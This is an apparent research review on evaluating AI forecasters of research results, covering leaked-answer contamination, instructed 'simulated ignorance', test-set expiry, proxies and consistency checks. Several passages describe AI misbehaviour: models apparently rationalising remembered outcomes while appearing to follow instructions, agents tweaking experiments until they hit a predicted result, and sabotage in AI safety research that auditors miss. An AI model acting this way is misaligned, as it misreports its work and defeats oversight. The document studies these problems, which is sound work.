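Some sites had updated a page without changing its date, and others showed current headlines beside an old article. A page can also reveal the answer by omission. One timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and listed no war, which answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024. A laboratory's list of achievements that runs to 2028 and omits a project suggests that the project failed.

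El Lahib and colleagues then had a model forecast 93 questions for which at least one page gave the answer. Its Brier score was 0.108 with the most revealing pages and 0.242 with pages that contained no later information. The effect would be smaller across all questions, because these 93 were selected for having a leaked answer.

Removing such pages doesn't correct the order of the remaining results. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only during the pandemic. A search in 2029 for ways to stop models abandoning correct answers might likewise put early drafts of the successful method at the top.

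Sometimes a question reveals its answer because its writer knew what had happened. Paleka and colleagues cite a question, generated from a news report, about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular Detroit block. Hardly anyone would think to ask this beforehand. They found that even weak classifiers could answer more than 80% of the yes/no questions in that dataset. In the running example, a tester who had read the paper might describe the plan as "training on cheaply collected conversations", a detail that mattered only because the labels turned out to be bad.

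Finally, the choice of questions can reveal the answer. Suppose the tester asks in 2029 whether any team will reach 20% before 2035. If the test includes only settled questions, the answer must be "yes", because a "no" can't be confirmed until 2035. Paleka and colleagues found this problem in at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset and at least 10% in another. They recommend using a question only if the tester could by now have confirmed every possible answer. That rule doesn't prevent a subtler bias, in which testers choose a method that became famous because it worked.

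Famous results are also the ones a model is most likely to have memorized. In Zhang and Stadie's experiment with 64 documents per question, the gain from leaked outcomes was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. Surprising, widely discussed results are therefore especially likely to inflate a score, and they are also the results a funder would most like an assessor to foresee.

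### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

If a model could set aside everything it had learned after a given date, testers could use almost any finished research. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this when instructed to. They gave nine models 477 yes/no questions from Metaculus tournaments. The answers to 201 were known before the earliest of the models' knowledge cutoffs, and the answers to the other 276 became known after the latest one.

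Each model answered every question three times under each of four prompts. The prompts asked for a probability either directly or after written reasoning, with or without an instruction to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. If the instruction worked, the models would do about equally well on the earlier and later questions.

Without the instruction, the average Brier score was roughly 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones. The instruction closed 48% of this gap, leaving about 0.07. It closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because models have read much more about elections and wars.

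The table shows the gaps that remained with the instruction in place. The three models in the first row had extra training to reason at length before answering.

| Models | Direct answer | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Three reasoning models | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Six other models | 0.064 | 0.067 |

The gaps were slightly larger when the models were asked for reasoning. Reasoning models also had larger gaps than the others. Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning models learn to justify an answer they already have, because their training rewards both correct answers and text that appears to follow instructions. They didn't test this explanation, and a difference between three models and six others could have many causes.

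### Clean reasoning, contaminated forecasts

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o check the models' written reasoning for references to anything after the instructed date. It found none in 98.8% of the reasoning models' answers and 98.2% of the other models' answers. On a sample of 36, human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o 94% of the time.

This kind of check catches forbidden facts, but it can't detect when the final number depends on something the text leaves out. One question was whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by 1 January 2024. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that lasting ceasefires within a year are rare, gave 10% to 20% as a rough starting point, and then forecast 4%. There was no ceasefire. There may have been legitimate reasons to go lower, and a reviewer would find nothing wrong with the argument. But if the model would have forecast 15% without knowing the outcome, going down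 to 4% improved its Brier score from 0.0225 to 0.0016. Many such shifts in the right direction would create a gap even if no sentence looked suspicious.

The same could happen with the training method. A model that half remembers the paper could write that the method may only make the trained model stubborn and that its gains may be narrow, as the guarded system did before anyone had run the experiment. It could then forecast 10% when it would have forecast 40% without that memory. A tester can discard answers that mention later events, but the remaining ones may still be contaminated.

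### The same questions on either side of a cutoff

To check whether the later questions were simply harder, Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from the last three months of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2's training data ran to about the end of that year, while GPT-5.1's stopped in September. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the better (lower) Brier score, 0.136 compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1.

Li and colleagues argue that DeepSeek-V3.2's advantage on the late-2024 questions doesn't come from being the better forecaster. On questions from after both models' cutoffs, the two scored about the same, with 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.21 for GPT-5.1 (lower is better). After allowing for that small difference, DeepSeek-V3.2's advantage on the late-2024 questions is nearly 0.09.

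Two other results count against the idea that the later questions were harder. Each model's score worsened sharply at its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Early forecasts by people on Metaculus were about equally accurate on both sets, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243.

Still, DeepSeek-V3.2 may not have memorized the outcomes. Its training data also included ordinary news from autumn 2024, which would help anyone forecast events that December. Zhang and Stadie show how much recent background can matter. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no answer could have been in the training data. Four of the five still did better on the older half of their questions, by up to 0.061 relative to the crowd's forecasts, a pattern testers often read as contamination.

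The sharp drops in the models' scores suggest memory of outcomes, which should end at the cutoff, while the benefit of recent background should fade gradually. However, quarterly averages can't clearly distinguish a sudden drop from a steep but gradual one. Either way, the late-2024 score isn't a fair measure of forecasting from January 2023, because the instruction ruled out the background news too.

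### Why CUSP showed so little difference

Wu and colleagues found much smaller differences between events before and after the cutoff. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the four models with events in both periods.

| Model | Yes/no questions | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −1.2 | −3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +3.1 | −6.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | −0.8 | −3.0 |
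| GPT-OSS-20B | +5.0 | −3.1 |

If the models already had the answers to the earlier questions, their accuracy should have fallen on questions from after the cutoff. On the yes/no questions, two models were more accurate on the later ones and two were slightly less accurate.

One reason may be that the findings are obscure. Thousands of articles report who won an election, whereas a specific result about a drug in mice may appear in one paper and a few summaries. This fits the simulated-ignorance study, where the remaining gap was 0.111 for politics and geopolitics but only 0.010 for business.

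Another reason is that Wu and colleagues made the questions with the answer "no" by altering true findings. A vague memory of a paper helps with the original claim but can mislead on the altered one. Suppose a model remembers 40% of the papers, answers "yes" to both versions of those claims, and guesses on the rest. It gets 70% of the original claims right (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5) but only 30% of the altered ones (0.6 × 0.5). Its average is 50%, the same as for a model that has never seen the papers.

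Scores near 50% on both sides of the cutoff therefore show only that any memory of the papers didn't help the models, not that the models were uncontaminated. Even looking up the papers helped GPT-5.4 only a little on these questions, so a partial memory could hardly have helped much. Looking them up helped far more on the multiple-choice questions, where all four models scored 3 to 6 points lower after the cutoff. That gap could reflect mild contamination or the benefit of recent background knowledge.

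Zhang and Stadie cite work showing that when a language model writes or rewrites the test questions, the tested model's accuracy may not fall after its training cutoff, even if it has seen the source material. They also prove that no one can tell from forecasts and outcomes alone how much leakage has improved a score. Suppose that, without leakage, a model would score 0.24 on older questions and 0.20 on newer ones, where lower is better. A leak that improved the older score by 0.04 would make the two scores equal, so comparing them would show no sign of leakage.

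Li and colleagues, a different group, also found little difference in their Polymarket test. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.211 (lower is better) on questions settled by the end of 2024 and 0.183 on those settled from the end of June 2025. The two older Qwen models improved by similar amounts, so the later questions were probably easier, which could hide any advantage Claude had from already knowing the earlier answers. The Claude models may also have remembered prominent events. On the earlier questions, they did at least as well on heavily traded markets as on thinly traded ones, but on the later questions they did worse on the heavily traded ones. This evidence is weak because three of the four Claude models have listed cutoffs after June 2025.

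Contamination is probably a smaller problem for obscure research results than for elections. But a tester can't take CUSP's small differences as evidence that its earlier questions are safe to use.

### What the remedies leave open

The simplest remedy is to use only results that became public after the model's cutoff. Because stated cutoffs are unreliable, Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months. Using only results that came out after the model's release is stricter, because its training data can't include anything later. Even then, the developer may add recent facts to the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. Claude's instructions reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. Using later results also doesn't help when the wording or selection of questions reveals the answer.

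If there are too few recent questions, Zhang and Stadie suggest estimating the inflation with a second model that can't have seen any of the answers. Suppose the model under test scores 0.15 before its cutoff and 0.21 after it, while the comparison model scores 0.19 and 0.21 on the same questions. Timing accounts for 0.02 of the tested model's 0.06 change, because the comparison model changed by that much, and the other 0.04 is the estimated inflation. Adding 0.04 to 0.15 gives a corrected score of 0.19 on the earlier questions.

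This works only if timing affects both models' forecasts in the same way when neither has seen the answer. In one test, Zhang and Stadie found an apparent leak of 0.055 when they used the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo for comparison, but no significant leak when they used a better-matched model. They also looked for sudden changes at the cutoffs of several leading models and found a clear one only for GPT-5.5. That change was 0.078, based on just 60 questions from before the cutoff. Their tests could easily have missed leaks smaller than about 0.05.

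*OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) has three safeguards for models that search the web. It admits a question only if the model's cutoff falls on or before the forecast date and the answer came after that date. It limits searches to pages dated at least a day before the answer. A second model then removes any results that contain information from after that limit. The second model is given the search results and the date limit but not the question or the answer, so it can't select evidence that favours the right forecast.

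Ma and colleagues tested the system on 300 questions about events from March to September 2026. They had four models answer without search, with search under all the safeguards, and with search under only the date limit. GLM-5 scored 45 out of 100 without search, 56 with all the safeguards and 72 with only the date limit. Removing the filter raised the four models' scores by 13 to 16 points, more than the 11-point gap between the best and worst of the 27 model configurations in their main test. Part of this increase is legitimate, because the filter also discards useful material such as schedules of future events.

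An audit of 10,000 filtered search results found later facts in 137 of them (1.37%). People confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in a sample of 1,000 results that the audit had passed. But a forecast may draw on several results. A model could retrieve up to 20, and the filter kept about two fifths in the four-model comparison, which leaves about eight. If the leaks are spread at random, roughly one forecast in ten would include at least one (1 − 0.9863⁸ ≈ 10%), though the leak might not be relevant to the answer.

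OracleProto relies on stated cutoffs, and it can't detect a question whose wording presupposes the outcome. It also fails if the answer became public before the date on record, as happened with a motor race in Monaco. A research test would have the same problem if a preprint or talk revealed the result before the recorded date. The date limit is also generous for research, because it lets the model read everything published until the day before the answer. A tester who wants to know what a funder could have predicted would have to end the search on the day the team submitted its proposal, perhaps years earlier.

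Unpublished results avoid most of these problems. The Center for Open Science withheld the outcomes in its replication challenge, and Wen and colleagues tested their system on 33 pairs from unpublished AI projects. Such answers should not appear in training data or search results unless somebody has given a talk or posted a summary. The tester still knows the results when writing the questions, so the wording can give them away. Unpublished results are also scarce, and they lose this advantage once published.

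Models trained only on older text can't have learned about later events if their developers dated every document correctly. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) uses a series of such models, each with a fixed cutoff, to study how language models read central-bank statements. A tester could give the same research questions to a model with a cutoff before the results and one with a cutoff after them, then check whether the later model does better only on questions whose results it could have read. But an older model's score is weak evidence of how well the current system that a funder wants to use would perform. Zhang and Stadie make the same objection to retraining a model on older text, because its cutoff would have to precede every question, leaving it too out of date to represent the model under test.

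Memorisation probes test directly whether a model has already learned an outcome. *Reading or Remembering?* describes probes that give a model only a date and ask about an outcome it could have learned only from text written after that date. In the running example, the tester could name the team and ask what failure rate its method achieved. If the model answers 24%, the tester should discard the question. A wrong answer is less informative, because a memory too vague to produce the number may still affect the model's forecast.

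Another kind of probe estimates whether a document was in the training data, usually from how well the model predicts its text. Zhang and Stadie cite evidence that such probes do little better than chance on large language models. Even a perfect probe would miss a result that the model learned only from later papers.

### Why a clean test set expires

A question is clean for a model only if its answer became public after that model's training cutoff. As developers train new models on newer text, the same questions become unusable for those models. CUSP has 6,411 yes/no questions about events from January 2024 to March 2026.

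| Model | Cutoff | Questions from after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 6,411 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | June 2024 | 5,462 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | 3,895 |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 1,834 |

Only 29% of the questions are left for GPT-5.4, and none would be left for a model trained on text up to April 2026. Publishing a test can worsen contamination by putting the questions and answers together online, where developers may collect them for training.

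To compare models fairly, a tester needs questions from after every model's training cutoff, because otherwise the model with the latest cutoff may win only because its training data included the answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat GPT-5.1 by 0.068 on the late-2024 questions but trailed it by 0.02 on questions from after both cutoffs, so a funder that relied on the late-2024 questions would have chosen the wrong model.

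Giving each model its own set of recent questions would prevent contamination, but one set might be easier than another. A shared set can include only questions that are clean for the newest model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has 3,895 clean questions in CUSP, but only 1,834 of them can be used to compare it with GPT-5.4. Even on those, GPT-5.4 has more recent background knowledge. That knowledge is useful to a funder choosing a system today, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.4 is better at judging research.

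Ma and colleagues' 300 questions were uncontaminated for all 27 configurations, but only by one day. The latest knowledge cutoff they recorded for a model was 10 March 2026, and the earliest search limit was 11 March. A model trained on text up to the end of September 2026 could have seen the answers to all 300. Testers can keep adding newer questions, but research projects often take years, and each result is usable only for models trained before it became public.

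## Slow feedback and ways to shorten it

New research results make the cleanest test questions, but they arrive slowly. In the running example, a team hopes to halve the rate at which its model abandons correct answers. The table follows that project from a forecast on 1 September 2026 to the second team's result. The last column uses data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index of model capability. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models led the index in turn, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

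| Step | Date | Months since the forecast | Changes of leading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The funder approves the grant | 1 January 2027 | 4 | 2 |
| The first team reports a rate of 24% | 30 June 2027 | 10 | 6 |
| Its paper appears | 1 December 2027 | 15 | 9 |
| A second team reports 17% | 30 June 2028 | 22 | 14 |

The times for funding and publication are assumptions, but real projects give some idea of how long the other steps take. Si and colleagues allowed three months for each of their small projects on prompting language models. The SCORE programme published its replication results in 2026, 8 to 17 years after the original papers. The Social Science Prediction Platform, a website that collects forecasts of research results, quotes Chris Blattman of the University of Chicago on a ten-year follow-up of an anti-violence programme.

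Models probably become obsolete more slowly than the seven-week figure suggests. Epoch AI counts any rise in the index as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, and a funder can keep using a model after another overtakes it. But even if each model led for twice as long, the lead would change about seven times before the second team's result.

### Whose accuracy the score describes

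The score in the example describes one model with the prompt and settings used in September 2026. By June 2028 the funder will probably want to use a different model, and may be unable to run the old one. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) couldn't test a leading forecasting system published in February 2024 because it relied on a Google news service that was no longer available.

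A person's forecasting record stays useful for longer than an AI model's. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, found that people who forecast one study accurately also tended to do well on others. A new model is a different forecaster, so the old model's record is useful only if the two perform similarly under the same procedure.

Vivalt (2026) directly compared six models in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* She gave them the public plans of economics studies, mostly randomised trials, and asked them to predict the effects without searching the web. The table shows each model's average squared error, in squared standard deviations of the outcome, on the same 862 questions from 21 papers. All the results came out after the newest model's stated cutoff.

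| Forecaster | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0226 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0233 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0235 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 |
| Always predicting the other papers' mean effect | 0.0348 |
| Always predicting no effect | 0.0400 |

A funder that replaced any of the last five models with another of the five would have seen little change in accuracy. Their order means little, because repeating the same requests to Fable 5 on a larger set of questions changed its error by 0.0027, more than the whole spread among the five. Replacing GPT-5.1 would have made a clearer difference. A model's record can therefore give a rough idea of its successor's accuracy, at least on questions like these.

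Corrections for poor calibration may carry over less well to new models. Vivalt also asked for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time. GPT-5.1's ranges contained it 65% of the time, and the other models' ranges contained it between 75% and 83% of the time. If a funder had learned to widen GPT-5.1's ranges and did the same for its successors, their ranges would have been too wide.

Keeping the procedure the same also means keeping the model's settings the same. Reducing Opus 4.8's reasoning and output limit raised its error on the 21 papers by 9%, a larger change than switching to GPT-5.5 would have caused.

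The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, also has the shortest record, with 21 papers compared with 36 for the models with the earliest cutoffs. A tester can link an old model's record to a new model by running both models on the same recent questions. This shows how much the change of model matters before the new one has built up its own record.

### Paying for the experiments

A tester can also commission the research instead of waiting for someone to fund it. In a 2025 study by Si and colleagues, 43 researchers spent an average of 103 hours each carrying out ideas from human experts or a language model. 58 reviewers then wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects without knowing where the ideas had come from. Other reviewers had scored the same ideas before anyone tried them.

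| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before the experiments, reviewers expected the AI ideas to be 1.2 points more effective than the human ideas. Afterwards, they rated them 0.7 points less effective. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. It is less certain that the human ideas were better, because none of the final differences is significant when each project counts once. Three of the four become significant if every review counts separately, but reviews of the same project aren't independent.

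The reviewers changed their minds partly because they now had results to read. One gave a low overall score to an AI idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" because it hardly improved on prompting the model to show empathy. Across the ideas, scores from before and after the experiments were mostly weakly correlated, and for excitement about the AI ideas the correlation was moderately negative. A tester who had used the first reviewers' scores as the known answers would have learned very little about which ideas worked.

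Commissioning also provides outcomes for ideas that no funder would have chosen. Of the 66 researchers who started, 23 didn't finish, but only one stopped because of the idea, so the missing outcomes probably introduce little bias.

The main drawback is cost. Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour, a $600 bonus for finishing and $50 per review, or about $2,900 per idea before computing costs. At that price, a test with 132 questions, the size of the first round of the replication challenge, would cost about $380,000. The price and the three-month limit could be kept this low because all the ideas were for new ways of prompting a model. Training large models or collecting extensive data would cost far more and take longer. The outcome is also still a reviewer's score, though a better informed one. A tester who wants a definite answer would have to set a numerical target for each project in advance.

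### Registering forecasts for experiments already under way

It is much cheaper to record forecasts for experiments that other people have already scheduled. On the Social Science Prediction Platform, researchers post a study and forecasters predict its results. The site lists 150 studies and 76,313 predictions. DellaVigna and Vivalt analysed all 100 projects posted from 2020 to 2024. The average forecast predicted the actual effect well, although forecasters tended to overestimate effects, and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

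The wait between a forecast and its result can be much shorter than the project. Blattman's team surveyed experts ahead of the ten-year follow-up rather than when the programme began. A tester can likewise ask each new AI model about every pending project as soon as the model is released. In the running example, a tester who questioned a model released in May 2027 would wait only a few weeks for the first team's result. But that model might also have had access to early reports from the team, so its score wouldn't be comparable with that of a model that had only the proposal.

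This works only with a large stock of pending projects. A model typically leads Epoch AI's index for seven weeks, so a tester would need about 19 results a week to collect 132 in that time.

Many registered forecasts never get a result to be checked against. DellaVigna and Vivalt had results for only 66 of the 100 projects. In her later study, Vivalt drew 14,103 questions from the plans of 39 studies that had already released a paper. She could match 5,307 of them to a reported result, and only 1,459, about a tenth of the original questions, passed all her checks. If researchers tend to leave out disappointing results, the missing results will also make forecasters look less optimistic than they are. A tester should therefore register far more questions than the test needs and agree with each team in advance on which results it will report.

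### Why early answers mislead

Interim scores based only on the projects with known results can be biased, because projects that finish quickly may differ from the rest. A team whose method fails in a pilot may stop within weeks, while a team with promising results keeps testing. In other fields the successes may come first, because teams hurry to publish them and nobody records a failure until the deadline passes.

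The next table shows both cases for 100 projects, of which 40 eventually succeed. Three forecasters can't tell the projects apart, so each gives every project the same probability. The last three columns show their Brier scores.

| Projects scored | Successes | Failures | Always 10% | Always 40% | Always 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one year, if failures come first | 4 | 30 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
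| After one year, if successes come first | 24 | 6 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| All 100, at the end | 40 | 60 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

The forecaster who always says 40% is right about the base rate and has the best final score, but after one year is behind the pessimist in the first case and the optimist in the second. Adding more projects wouldn't fix this, because the bias comes from which projects finish first.

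Testers can also miss early failures. In their paper on the pitfalls of testing forecasters, Paleka and colleagues give the example of a company that closes in early 2025. The press then writes little about it, so a tester who builds questions from news reports is unlikely to ask about its revenue later that year, even though the correct answer would be zero. Likewise, a tester who looks for the results of two-year projects may never hear about a team that gave up in the second month.

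To avoid both problems, the tester can list the projects at the start, set a date for each question, and score each question only after its date has passed for the whole group. This means waiting for the slowest projects, but the dates can be early if the questions are about a stage that every project will have reached by then.

### Early milestones as stand-ins

An early milestone or a short version of the experiment can serve as a proxy for the final outcome. This gives faster feedback but can rank proposals in the wrong order. In the running example, a rival team has the model check a reference text before it replies. Suppose the funder pays for both projects and compares their failure rates after four weeks.

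| Method | At the start | After 4 weeks, 100 questions | At the end, 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on user objections | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Checking a reference text | 40% | 30% | 29% |

Checking a reference text works almost at once and then hardly improves, while training takes months to reach its full effect. A forecaster who gave the training method a 70% chance of ending with the lower rate gets a Brier score of 0.09 on the final result but 0.49 on the four-week result. A forecaster who gave it 30% gets these two scores the other way round. The four-week result is also noisy, because with only 100 questions per method the six-point gap has a standard error of about seven points.

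Random errors in a proxy only make the test less efficient. Suppose a proxy puts 80% of pairs in the right order, and a forecaster picks the true winner in 70% of them. If their errors are independent, the forecaster will agree with the proxy 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of the time. The forecaster's lead over guessing shrinks from 20 points to 12, so the tester needs nearly three times as many pairs to detect it. The proxy may still be worthwhile if each result takes four weeks instead of ten months.

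Errors that favour one kind of proposal are more harmful. A four-week test favours any forecaster who prefers methods that work quickly, and more pairs would only make that forecaster's skill look more certain. The tester needs some projects with both an early and a final result to find out how often the proxy misleads. This means waiting the full time for the final results, but the tester can reuse the answer for similar projects.

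Short trials seem informative for machine-learning programs. In the test by Foster and colleagues, five minutes of trials made agents clearly better at choosing between two programs, though they still chose wrongly in more than a fifth of pairs.

Si and colleagues suggest training models on past results to estimate how effective an idea would be without carrying it out. Such a model could help a funder choose ideas, but its estimates can't replace actual results when scoring an AI's assessments, because that would only compare one forecast with another.

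### Checking forecasts against each other

Some errors are detectable before the outcome is known. If the enthusiastic system gives an 85% chance that the failure rate will be 20% or lower and, in a separate conversation, a 30% chance that it will be higher, the two probabilities add up to 115%, so at least one must be wrong.

The two forecasts add up to 115%. Taking 7.5 points off each gives 77.5% and 22.5%, which improves the sum of the two Brier scores by 0.15²/2, or about 0.011, whether or not the team reaches its target. The check therefore proves that the system's forecasts could have been better. But the correction is small, and it leaves a forecast of 77.5% for something that didn't happen.

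A tester can also compare a system's forecast for a whole plan with its forecasts for the parts. Suppose the system gives a 70% chance that the team will finish training on time, and a 60% chance that the team will reach 20% if it finishes on time. The chance of both should then be 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%. If the system gives 60% for both, its forecasts are inconsistent.

In *Consistency Checks*, Paleka and colleagues tested whether more consistent forecasters are also more accurate. They applied ten consistency checks to eight language models from 2024, with and without written reasoning, and measured each inconsistency by the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading against the forecasts. They correlated this measure with the forecasters' Brier scores on questions with known answers. A correlation near 1 means that the less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

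| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| A claim, and "this or that" | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| A claim, and "this and that" | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| A first part, a second part given the first, and both together | 0.92 | 0.71 |

The last check predicts accuracy best and is also the one that fits a plan with several steps. Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested only a limited selection of forecasters, and that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Scores on a general knowledge exam also correlated with accuracy, at 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets of questions. Consistency may therefore partly reflect a model's overall capability, which is easier to measure with a benchmark.

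A forecaster can pass the checks without being accurate. One who always says 50% passes the negation check perfectly, and *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* cites evidence that language models tend to hedge towards 50% on yes/no questions. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to make them more consistent with one another. The adjusted forecasts did better on the checks used for the adjustment but were not reliably more accurate. A developer who trained a model to pass the checks could therefore get consistent forecasts that are no more accurate than before.

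The checks are most useful for questions that won't be answered for years. Paleka and colleagues built a set of 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, and a tester can apply them to a new model the day it comes out. If the model fails badly, it needs more work, but it still has to be tested against outcomes even if it passes.

### Letting AI agents run the experiments

AI agents could shorten experiments, at least those that need only computers. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* describes an automated system that reanalysed 180 published studies, and notes that 507 people took several years to reanalyse 100.

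On 82 studies that both had reanalysed, the AI system reached the original conclusion 95% of the time and people 83%. The original conclusions could be wrong, so this doesn't mean that the AI system was more accurate. Its effect sizes correlated at 0.46 with the original ones but only 0.11 with those from the human reanalyses. The researchers suggest that the system may have followed the papers more closely because they had told it to test each paper's claim, whereas people may have chosen their own methods. Telling the system to support the claim or to be sceptical of it made only a small difference, so its agreement with the papers doesn't seem to be simply sycophancy.

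An agent that carries out a proposal might be similarly influenced by the result the proposal predicts. If it keeps changing details until the failure rate falls to the predicted 20%, it will record a success that another team might not be able to repeat. An agent can also fail to make a sound method work. If it fails with one in five methods that would have succeeded, and never records a false success, a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 80% predictions will come true only 64% of the time, and the tester will wrongly conclude the forecaster was overconfident.

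Errors are harder to notice when the same model makes the forecast and runs the experiment. If it misunderstands a method, it may predict failure, implement the method badly and then appear to have been right. Using different models reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because they may share misunderstandings.

The tester can estimate the error rate by having people repeat a random sample of the experiments. The sample would have to be small, because repeating an experiment costs far more than checking a published table. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen and colleagues paid students only $5 for each outcome they checked against a paper.

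Agents can also leave gaps in the record. According to *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, most research agents run every candidate idea, but some use a language model to choose which ideas to run in full. Those agents produce outcomes only for the ideas the model chose, which is the same problem as scoring an assessor only on funded proposals.

In the running example, an agent that did the team's work in a week instead of six months would bring the first result forward from month ten to about month four. The leading model would have changed twice by then, instead of six times. The funder's decision would take as long as before, and no agent could speed up the ten-year follow-up of the anti-violence programme.

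## What a forecasting record shows about assessments of safety proposals

Faster experiments help only with claims that experiments can settle, and assessments of safety proposals usually include other claims too. In the running example, suppose the enthusiastic system recommends that developers adopt the training method because it will make their models safer. A developer who follows this recommendation relies on three separate claims.

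| Claim | A question that would test it | When the answer arrives | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method reduces the failure in present models | Will the rate be 20% or lower on the 1,000 questions? | June 2027 | Very little |
| The reduction holds in other or stronger models | Will the method also halve the rate in the team's next model? | Perhaps 2028 | All the models after that one |
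| No important failure goes unmeasured | Will anyone report a serious fault that the test missed by the end of 2030? | When someone finds one, or else at the end of 2030 | Faults that nobody has found |

The team's own result settles the claim about present models. Each time someone tries the method on a new model, they test the claim about other models again. One clear failure would refute that claim, but a success shows only that the method works on the model tested, and the developer mostly wants to know about models that don't exist yet.

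The absence of reported faults is weak evidence that a method has no unmeasured failures. Suppose half of all such methods cause a serious fault that the team's test misses, such as a model that talks users out of correct objections. Suppose each fault has a 30% chance of coming to light by 2030. Someone will then report a fault in 15% of the methods. A forecaster who gives every method an 85% chance of no report is perfectly calibrated, yet only half the methods are sound. If no one has reported a fault in a particular method by 2030, the chance that it has one falls only from 50% to 41% (0.35/0.85).

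### The nearest direct tests

The tests on AI research ideas include some safety methods, but too few to show how well AI systems assess safety proposals. The worked example in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* is a pair of jailbreaking methods, and alignment is one of the five topics on which experts competed with the fine-tuned system. Each topic had only 6 to 12 pairs, and the paper gives no separate score for alignment. Even a score based on 12 pairs would have a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

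*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. A forecaster receives a training dataset, a description of a model and the definition of a failure such as sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth), then estimates the probability that training the model on the data will make the failure more common. To check the forecasts, the researchers trained 17 models on 32 datasets and had the models answer multiple-choice questions before and after training. They counted a failure as more common only if the increase was statistically significant and larger than the change that harmless data caused in the same model.

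They scored the forecasts on 426 questions about the five most capable models, and the answer was "yes" for about 22% of these.

| Forecaster | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the frontier models without extra help | 0.65 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given four signals | 0.79 | 0.206 |
| A statistical model using the same four signals | 0.80 | 0.134 |
| Always 22% | 0.50 | 0.17 |

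The four signals are how often the failure appeared in weaker models after training, how often the model shows it before training, and two scores from an AI system that inspects the data. Without these signals, frontier models forecast about as well as chance. Claude Fable 5, for instance, was right 51% of the time on a set with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. Models asked to forecast their own behaviour did slightly worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.45.

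The test is smaller than it looks, because its 426 questions cover five models and 16 kinds of failure and so could come from as few as six datasets. The researchers also deliberately put misbehaviour in some of the datasets. The questions are about training that may do harm, whereas a safety proposal is about training that is supposed to do good. In another test, reported in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), researchers and ten AI models both did poorly at forecasting the results of six AI safety experiments.

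### Could automated researchers supply the known answers?

An August 2026 study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), produced far more outcomes of the kind a tester needs. It used AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to look for ways to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. Each agent repeatedly proposed a method, trained the model with it for about 30 minutes, and received its scores on three to five safety benchmarks.

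A method's score is the percentage it closes of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. In the running example, halving the failure rate would close 50% of the gap. Chen, Wen and Kirchner combine the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that does not improve every benchmark scores zero. The best methods closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking and 82% for deception. For sycophancy, the failure most like the one in the example, the best valid method out of 221 closed only 26%. The comparison is rough, because the example uses a single test and allows months of work. Still, an assessor who knew the 26% figure would probably hesitate to give an 85% chance of success to a method that has to close half the gap.

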